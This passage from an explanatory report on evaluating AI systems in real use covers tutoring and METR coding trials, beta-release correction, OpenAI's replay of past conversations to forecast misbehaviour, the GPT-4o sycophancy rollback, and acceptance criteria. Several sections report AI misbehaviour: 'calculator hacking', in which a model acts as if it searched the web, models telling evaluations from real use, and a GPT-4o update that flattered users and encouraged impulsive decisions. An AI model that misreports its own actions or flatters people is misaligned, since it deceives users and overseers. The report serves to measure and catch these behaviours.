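Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations where the two groups taught sections of the same course. Across all courses they fell by 0.29, with weaker statistical evidence. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90. Most requests (73.8%) were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues suggest that access may have reduced students' engagement with the rest of the course.

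Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that access to the assistant lowered performance by 0.37 standard deviations. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If access harmed only the students who used the assistant, their performance would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would move a median student to the bottom 1% of the class.

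The offer may have affected students who never used the assistant, perhaps because they took it as permission to use other chatbots. The result could also be due to chance. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could shift a group's average, and the instructors set the grades themselves, whereas an outside firm did the testing in Sierra Leone. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using the assistant harms students, but better evidence that adding one to a course and leaving students to find it does not raise grades.

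#### Which explanations the trials tested

None of the three trials tested whether tutors work better when teachers lead, because none assigned some classrooms to a teacher-led tutor and others to the same tutor without a teacher. In the table, tutors worked when teachers led and failed when students were left alone, but the trials also differ in age group, subject, length, country and software, any of which might explain the results.

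In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers in both groups received the same training, so training alone cannot explain the gain. In the Tennessee trial, pupils who started further behind did not respond measurably differently from the others, which gives little support to the idea that the gains were small because the pupils were weak. However, the estimates were too rough to exclude moderate differences.

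One explanation for low use in Tennessee was that pupils had to click to open the tutor. In January 2026, Khan Academy made it open by default, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it suggests that the click was not the main obstacle. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured approach. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when the AI was part of a routine that kept pupils practising until they had mastered an exercise, though the gains were only marginally significant.

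The measured gain also depends on what the comparison group receives. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, teachers in the comparison grades used practice software too, so the trial compared Khanmigo with other programs as well as ordinary teaching. The comparison classrooms in Sierra Leone had standard lessons, in a country short of qualified teachers. The same tutor could therefore produce a larger gain in Sierra Leone even if it taught equally well in both places.

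In Maryland, instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards an answer, but only two had that setting on at the end of the semester. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the assistant as the university introduced it.

### METR's trials with programmers

Grades and test scores don't rely on users' own estimates. When a system is meant to save time, asking people how much it saved them is easier than measuring it, but a trial by the research organization METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) shows the risk of relying on their answers. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the study's software projects for an average of five years.

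Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens, noted how long each task took, and submitted the work for the project's usual review. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

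Randomly assigning tasks let a small group produce a useful comparison, because each programmer worked both with and without AI. Defining the tasks beforehand also avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or submitted changes. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, since AI may write longer code or people may split one change into several.

The measure was:

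change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even that would have been far from the speedup the programmers believed they had. METR (2025) therefore considered the evidence that developers overestimate the speedup from AI stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Economists and machine-learning researchers had also predicted time savings of almost 40%.

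The researchers looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not claim that AI slows programmers in general, or that later models would have the same effect. The participants knew their code very well, and the projects had strict quality standards. The programmers recorded their own times, which is a weakness, though noting the time for each task is less prone to error than judging months of work from memory.

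#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the time for a task had changed by −18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and by −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. It considers both figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI, for several reasons:

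- Refusal: more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.
- Withheld tasks: between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.
- Unfinished tasks: some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI. One finished none of them.
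- Pay: METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.
- Timing: some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

An invented example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference on the others, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If he keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining work falls from 14 hours to 12, a saving of only 14%.

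The data give this account some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks are like these, leaving them out lowers the average speedup. Nobody can recover the missing tasks, so the size of the bias remains a guess. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

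Time saved may also be the wrong outcome to measure. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. If a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the speedup is tenfold. But if nobody would have spent ten hours on the chart, it was worth much less than nine hours of saved work.

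### Objections and replies

#### Cost

Field trials can be expensive. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of programmers' time, which at $150 an hour comes to about $74,000 in pay alone. But most of the cost of a trial comes from recruiting people and measuring outcomes, and a company that already serves customers may have both the participants and the outcome data. Google recruited Fitbit users through an app they already had. In Tennessee, the researchers used a test that the district already gave to all pupils. The billing company could randomize customers who open the chat window and take the outcome from its payment records.

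#### Delay

The Tennessee trial ran for two school years, and Khan Academy redesigned its tutor after the trial's sessions had ended, so a school that reads the results now will get a different product. Google dealt with this problem by running a short trial and letting the model change. Pupils in Sierra Leone started with Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, as any class using the app would have done. The result therefore describes a way of teaching with Gemini more than a particular model. That makes it more likely to stay relevant after a model is replaced, but nobody can say how much each model contributed.

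Teachers can also run small trials themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports on pupils revising for their GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Those randomly assigned to the AI tutor Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who revised as usual.

#### Drop-out

Of the 929 pupils who took the first test in the Medly trial, 285 (30.7%) did not take the final one. The share was 33.2% in the comparison group and 27.7% in the Medly group. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but these losses could have made them differ by the final test.

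To estimate how much this might matter, researchers can even out the losses by removing 7.6% of the Medly pupils who stayed. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the highest scorers, the worst case for Medly, cuts the gain from 0.33 to about 0.18. The difference in drop-out rates alone would therefore not eliminate the gain, but the result could still be misleading if different kinds of pupils left the two groups.

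People sometimes stop using a system because it worked. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores had risen enough. Counting only those still attending would have excluded the pupils the programme had helped most, so Oreopoulos and Low kept testing everyone who had ever entered. By the last term, 40% of their sample were no longer attending, which dilutes the estimated effect. This is one reason they also report the 0.14 for a full year of participation.

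#### Users who refuse to go without AI

Better pay and shorter trials might persuade some of METR's programmers to work without AI, and METR lists both among its options. Its other options each give something up:

- It could set the tasks itself, which stops people from withholding them but makes the trial an experiment on set tasks.
- It could assign each programmer to work with or without AI throughout. Nobody could then hold back tasks by type, but even more people would refuse, and the results would be less precise.
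- It could rely on questionnaires, although its own trial showed how wrong people can be about their speed.
- It could study records of ordinary work, which have no comparison group chosen by chance.
- It could test AI agents working alone, which leaves out the users.

Refusal matters less when a trial compares two versions of a system. In the SymptomAI trial, everyone got a chatbot, and few users would have known that others had a different one. A company can also introduce a system region by region, in random order, and compare the regions that have it with those still waiting. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, but the comparison lasts only until the last region gets the system.

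#### Results from one place

The Maryland trial covered one university and one assistant. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reported the opposite result. The two findings are compatible because the trials used different tools and instructors played different parts in designing them. Google is running further trials of Guided Learning in several countries, which should show whether the gain in Sierra Leone depended on local conditions.

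This objection matters less when an organization runs a trial to guide its own decisions. Other universities should be cautious about the Maryland result, but Maryland's provost wanted to know what would happen at Maryland, and a trial on its own courses was the right way to find out. Similarly, the billing company would learn more from a trial with 2,000 of its own customers than from a larger trial of another company's assistant.

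## Usage records and users' ratings

Few companies can run a randomized trial for every new version of a system, but most collect evidence from people who are already using it. Much of this evidence comes from three sources:

- Beta releases: while outside users try an unfinished version, the software reports events such as crashes to the developer.
- Logs: the system stores what happened in each session, such as the messages, their times and any errors.
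- A/B tests: the developer randomly gives some users version A and others version B, then compares what the two groups do and how they rate it. This is a randomized trial, usually a short one, whose outcomes the software can collect by itself.

Usage records and users' ratings cover far more people than any observer could watch, and those people are doing their own tasks. But the software records only what passes through it, not what people do afterwards.

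### Correcting a beta release for differences in use

The Bell Labs engineers who blamed a failed prediction on a wrong operational profile had also used that profile to decide what to test. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* reports that the experience led them to consider changes to their system testing. Microsoft's Windows team later went further and measured the difference between beta use and ordinary use in order to correct for it. *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, by Xue, Li and colleagues, describes the method, which draws on data from more than 3 million users over more than three years.

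People had used Windows Vista with over 6 million applications and nearly half a million different devices, a variety that in-house testing could not imitate. Microsoft therefore released beta versions to the public and counted crashes and hangs per machine per day over the first 15 days after installation. A program counted as hung if it stopped responding for at least five seconds and the user then closed it. The team left out the 1% of machines with the most failures and the 1% with the fewest, partly because some beta machines were running automated tests.

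Although engineers had fixed thousands of problems between versions, the failure rate rose from the second beta to the release candidate (a nearly final version) and again to the finished product, because people used the versions differently. Of the machines running the second beta, 45% ran only one to three applications from outside Windows, and 6% ran ten or more. After release, 6% ran one to three and 44% ran ten or more. About 30% of the beta machines ran for less than a day in total over the 15 days, compared with 8% after release.

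An invented example with two kinds of machine shows how a better version can look worse:

| | Light use: failures per day | Heavy use: failures per day | Share of heavy use | Overall rate | Rate if 60% were heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Release candidate | 0.04 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.112 |

The release candidate fails less often on both kinds of machine, but its overall failure rate is higher because more people are using it heavily. If both versions ran on the same mix of machines, the release candidate would have the lower rate.

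Microsoft's procedure does this with ten kinds of machine:

1. Describe each machine by two numbers, how many popular applications it ran and how long it was on.
2. Take a reference sample of machines in ordinary use and let a clustering algorithm sort them into ten groups with similar numbers. In one sample, 18% of machines belonged to a group centred on 7 applications and 2.7 days of running time.
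3. Sort the beta machines into the same groups, and count some of them more than once until each group has the same share as in the reference sample.
4. Calculate the failure rate of the adjusted sample.

The team checked the method by comparing the failure rates of the release candidate and the finished product. The table shows the gap for Vista and for its first major update, SP1.

| | Crashes | Hangs |
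|---|---|---|
| Vista, before correction | 48.5% | 50.6% |
| Vista, after correction | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| SP1, before correction | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| SP1, after correction | 2.6% | 10.2% |

Part of the remaining gap may be real, because the finished product contained further fixes. People already used the SP1 release candidate much as they later used the product, so there was little difference in usage to correct for. The Vista figures are probably a best case, because the reference sample was a year of use of the released product, which no team has before release. For Windows 7, Microsoft had to use a year of data from Vista SP1 and assume that people would use the new system in a similar way.

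The correction also needs some beta users who behave like ordinary ones. It did not work for Microsoft's own employees because their machines were too uniform. For example, the whole Windows organization used the same anti-virus program. It also could not account for people who gave up early, because the team excluded any machine with less than 15 days of use. A user who abandoned the beta after a day because a display driver failed was therefore not counted.

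### Replaying past conversations through a new model

Microsoft could match its beta users to ordinary ones only by broad measures of use. Developers of language models can reuse the exact messages that people sent. OpenAI's researchers published an early version of this idea in 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

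1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade the replies against fixed instructions for each known kind, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
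5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

Because the new model writes only one reply, the user's earlier messages still fit, which would not be true if the whole conversation were replayed. However, this method does not show what the user would have written next. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts of how often the model misbehaves, the only outcome tested.

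#### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real figures, although those forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

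The team compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. For kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The difficult prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance.

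The second was to assume that nothing would change, which was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Its forecast was better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about the kinds that change this much, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

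The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, they found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The method's best success involved the same misbehaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which a replay would have revealed before that model's release.

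Models are also less likely to recognize replayed conversations as tests than conventional test conversations. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all of those from conventional tests as evaluations.

#### What a replay leaves out

A sample of conversations is likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the replay method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

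Replaying is also harder for a system that acts as well as talks. If the billing assistant looks up an account during a replay, the account may have changed since the customer wrote. Letting an unreleased model change live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used coding agents. At first, a judging model labelled the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model also had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

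Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users agreed to share their chats in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the true rate. They were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting. An outside auditor could use such data to estimate which failures are common in ordinary chat, but not to judge an agent that handles refunds.

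### A/B tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small share of users before it updates a model in ChatGPT. The test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well on these measures, but the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main scores, which had kept flattery in check. The model's memory of earlier chats may also have made the flattery worse in some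 cases.

Before release, OpenAI's laboratory tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model on the basis of the laboratory and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

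The release finished on Friday, 25 April. Over the weekend OpenAI saw that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

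These accounts come from OpenAI itself, which gave no figures from the A/B test and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But the company had little reason to invent the most damaging part, that it had overruled its own testers. It has since said it will treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and tests for sycophancy.

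OpenAI's A/B test randomly assigned users to two similar groups, so it probably measured correctly which model people liked. Random assignment did not prevent OpenAI from mistaking the model people liked for the one that was better for them.

#### Evidence that people prefer flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both approval and its effects. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Chance decided whether a participant's chatbot endorsed what they had done or did not flatter them. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. Those with the flattering chatbot:

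- rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again;
- thought themselves more in the right, by about 25%;
- were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

A company that looked only at quality ratings would have chosen the flattering chatbot. It is less clear whether the chatbot harmed these participants. The researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts in which it was unclear who was right, and they heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. They also measured people's intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised. A second experiment, with 804 people, used written disputes in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on participants' judgement were larger. The later version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026),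 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

Users' approval still matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a manner they were attached to, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying users. People may be right that a warm tone makes a system better for them. Ratings can show that they like the tone, but finding out whether it also misled them requires measuring what happened afterwards.

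### What questionnaires measure

A thumbs-up gives a developer one piece of information with no reason attached. Researchers who want more use questionnaires that many earlier studies have tried out. Two of the best known ask about different things:

- The System Usability Scale (SUS) asks how easy a system is to use. In the all-positive version, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is 2.5 × the sum of (rating − 1), so someone who answers 4 throughout scores 2.5 × 30 = 75. By a common rule of thumb, 70 to 85 is good and anything higher is excellent.
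- The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks how demanding a task felt. It covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. The simple version gives a single score from 0 to 100, where higher means more demanding.

In trust questionnaires, people report how much they rely on a system or believe what it tells them. High trust is good only if the system deserves it. Suppose the billing assistant is right in 90 of 100 cases. A customer who trusts every answer will accept ten wrong ones, and she will report more trust than a customer who checks the answers and catches the errors. A tester should therefore record both how much people trusted each answer and whether it was right.

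All these scores, like the ratings in NIST's ARIA pilot, describe how people felt about a system. They are the right evidence for frustration, which only the user can report, but poor evidence for speed or accuracy. The programmers in METR's study, for instance, believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

#### The "AI placebo" experiment

Expectations can affect ratings too. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click a series of targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did the task three times with the same mouse and settings, but the researchers described the mouse differently each time, in varying order. Once they said it was a normal mouse. The other two times they falsely said it had AI, which either predicted and corrected the student's movements or adapted to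 body signals from a sensor under the left hand that actually measured nothing.

Before each round, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to do. Afterwards they filled in both questionnaires. The researchers measured errors and throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. A target's difficulty is log₂(2 × distance ÷ width), so a target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16) = 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 bits per second. The study used a refined version of this formula, based on where people actually clicked.

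| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Body-signal AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (SUS) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Errors | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

The label raised expectations by about two points, a large and statistically clear effect. The researchers found no reliable difference in anything they measured during or after the task. The ten-point drop in usability for the body-signal mouse was significant on one statistical test but not on the one that suited the data better.

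In interviews, however, most students said they had noticed the AI helping, and some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster". None suspected a trick. A company that relied on these comments would have concluded that the nonexistent AI worked.

The study was small, and the students already knew what using a mouse feels like, which may have made them hard to mislead. Other studies have had mixed results. In one, believing that AI was helping them led people to rate their own performance higher both before and after a task, although their measured performance did not change. Ratings of a new chatbot may also be subject to such effects. Questions asked before people use a system measure its reputation. A developer who compares two versions should give both the same name and description, so that any difference in ratings comes from the versions themselves.

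### Activity and results

An objective count can still mislead if it counts the wrong thing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to see what changed after they adopted AI coding tools. The study measured several stages between typing code and giving people a finished program. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes, and a release is a packaged version for others to use. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool, autocomplete (which suggests code as the programmer types) and interactive agents (which write and edit code alongside the programmer).

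| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which work on a task alone, brings the total increase in commits to 180%, compared with 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates how much of the increase does not carry through to releases, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers therefore did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

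Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and faster typing does little to speed that up. They also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. The data cannot show whether the new apps are poor or users need more time to find them. Quartz (2026) notes that code written now may also take months to reach users, so part of the gap could close.

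A company would report a large gain from its coding tools if it counted lines of code, but a modest one if it counted releases. The billing company also has to choose what to count. If its assistant doubles the number of conversations, customers may like using it, or they may have to repeat their questions. The number of settled disputes is a better measure, though it takes longer to collect.

#### The need for a comparison group

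Nobody randomly assigned these programmers to use AI, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so comparing the weeks before and after adoption would make the extra work look like an effect of the tool. The researchers matched each adopter with a similar programmer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the previous year because many programmers in the current year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

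To test the method, the researchers applied it to two products without AI. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, activity rose by 413% in the first week, but the increase then settled at about 23%. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, produced a similar surge that soon faded. So even with a comparison group, activity in the first weeks after adoption is a poor guide to a tool's lasting effect. The later increases for AI tools were much larger than those for these two products, so busy periods alone are unlikely to explain them. The evidence is still weaker than a randomized trial would provide.

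### Users who leave no rating or no record

Most users never rate anything. Suppose 100 of the billing assistant's 2,000 customers in a month press a button, 80 of them thumbs-up. If satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to press one, then 80% of all customers are satisfied. If 6% of satisfied customers press a button but only 3% of dissatisfied ones do, because the others phone the helpline instead, then the 80 thumbs-up represent about 1,333 satisfied customers and the 20 thumbs-down about 667 dissatisfied ones, so only 67% are satisfied. The ratings are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show the company which case it is in. It could instead contact a random sample of customers who pressed nothing, or look up how their disputes ended.

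Departures also distort ratings over time. Suppose 700 of the assistant's 1,000 regular users are satisfied in January, and 200 of the other 300 then stop using it. In February, 700 of the remaining 800 are satisfied, so satisfaction has risen from 70% to 87.5% although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant is no better. The company should keep counting the people who left, as the researchers in Tennessee did with pupils who had left the remedial sessions.

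Privacy rules remove some people from the records altogether. OpenAI used conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for the subjects they least want recorded. Microsoft sampled only machines whose owners had agreed to send data, which left some companies and government agencies underrepresented. These exclusions are justified, but the people they remove may use the system differently from everyone else.

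Removing personal details from a record can remove information a tester needs. A reviewer cannot judge a reply about a late fee without the payment date and the bill amount. The billing company could replace each customer's name and account number with a random code, shift all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days, and let only a few trained reviewers read the result. It could then publish totals, as OpenAI does, but outsiders could not check how reviewers had graded the conversations.

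## Acceptance criteria, sample size and the decision

Test sessions, trials and usage records might show that a billing assistant goes badly wrong in 1.8% of conversations. The company should judge that rate against a limit it set before seeing the figure. The acceptance criterion should state this limit precisely enough that two testers working separately would reach the same verdict.

Zhao's illustrative criterion for the billing assistant has six parts:

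| Part | Billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers described by a dated operational profile |
| Unit of use | One conversation about a billing dispute |
| Failure and severity | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Threshold | Below 2.5% of conversations |
| Confidence | The one-sided 95% upper bound must be below the threshold |
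| Version | One fixed combination of model, instructions, documents, filters and permissions |

The upper bound is roughly the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. If an assistant's true failure rate is 2.5% or more, a company that follows this rule will accept it at most one time in 20. The 2.5% is only an example, and Zhao does not recommend it for real services.

The choice of unit matters because an assistant could meet a 2.5% limit applied to each reply and still fail in about 18% of conversations with eight replies (1 − 0.975⁸, if errors are independent). The criteria should also account for severity, since a clumsy phrase should not count as much as a wrong amount.

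An assistant that passed every dispute to staff would have no serious failures, so the company needs a second criterion, such as that the assistant settles at least 60% of disputes without staff. The company must also decide how to score conversations in which the customer stops replying.

*System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial firms from the open-source foundation FINOS, recommends that business owners, end users, developers, and risk and compliance staff agree on the criteria before testing begins. For systems built on language models, it allows a pass rate below 100%. It also advises testers to include unusual and borderline cases. These again need to be weighted by how often they occur.

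### Starting from what users need

Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes how a team chose its measures for the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses for children who are born blind. The glasses use sound to tell the child who is nearby and where they are. The face-recognition model had scored over 90% in earlier tests, but the whole system recognized only 10% of people in a realistic dataset, in which people did not always face the camera.

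The team used ten measures and found two most valuable. One was the time between a person coming into view and the child hearing that person's name, because the child should be able to say hello first. The other was the number of wrong identifications that lasted three or more video frames. The system corrected single mistakes by itself, but repeated ones made for a poor experience.

Accuracy per frame does not distinguish isolated errors from lasting ones. A system that is wrong in 30 of 1,000 frames is 97% accurate whether it makes 30 isolated errors or ten lasting mistakes of three frames each.

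When the PeopleLens glasses missed a face because the child was looking at someone's chest, the error mattered little, since the child could respond to the sound by looking up. But users were very confused when the system named people who had already left. Its acceptance criteria should therefore be stricter about naming absent people than about missing faces.

A customer facing disconnection needs to know the right amount before the deadline. A wrong amount that the assistant corrects two messages later may do no harm, so the criterion could be whether the customer has the right amount at the end of the conversation.

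### How many conversations the test needs

The calculation that shows how likely a test session is to miss a problem also gives the sample size. If the true rate of serious failures is 2.5%, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is 0.975ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 119 conversations (0.975¹¹⁹ = 4.9%). If serious failures occur, the company needs more conversations to reach the same confidence:

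| Serious failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% | 87% |
| 9 | 625 | 90% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the conversations are a random sample of real use and that one failure does not make another more likely.

The smallest test costs the least but often rejects good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail it 70% of the time. The company should therefore estimate how good the assistant is and choose a sample size that gives it a fair chance of passing.

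In Zhao's worked example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. Twelve serious failures in 667 conversations would give these figures. Since the upper bound is above the 2.5% limit, the company should not accept the assistant, although the true rate may well be below the limit. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

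The company should not keep extending the test until the assistant passes. Suppose it plans to stop at 119 conversations if there are no failures, extend the test to 188 if there is one, and extend it again to 250 if there are two. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% would then pass about 9% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%. Statisticians have methods for tests with several stopping points, but the company must choose a method before it starts testing.

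#### Conversations that are not independent

Five conversations with the same customer provide less information than conversations with five different customers, because if the assistant misunderstands how someone writes, it will probably do so again. The company can account for this with the design effect, as in randomized trials. If each customer supplies five conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the company must multiply its sample size by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. It needs 215 conversations from 43 customers if there are no serious failures, 340 from 68 customers if there is one, and 450 from 90 customers if there are two.

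A correlation of 0.2 is fairly strong for a rare event. If the overall failure rate is 2.5%, a customer who has had one serious failure has a 22% chance of another in any given later conversation (0.025 + 0.2 × 0.975). The company could instead test one conversation with each of 119 customers, which takes fewer conversations but more recruiting.

Conversations with different customers can also fail for the same reason. If someone uploads an outdated policy document on Monday, the assistant may give the same wrong advice to everyone who asks about it that day. Zhao recommends recording which conversations share a customer, an incident or a set of retrieved documents. Testers who spread the conversations over several weeks are also less likely to judge the assistant by one unusually good or bad day.

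#### A limit for each user group

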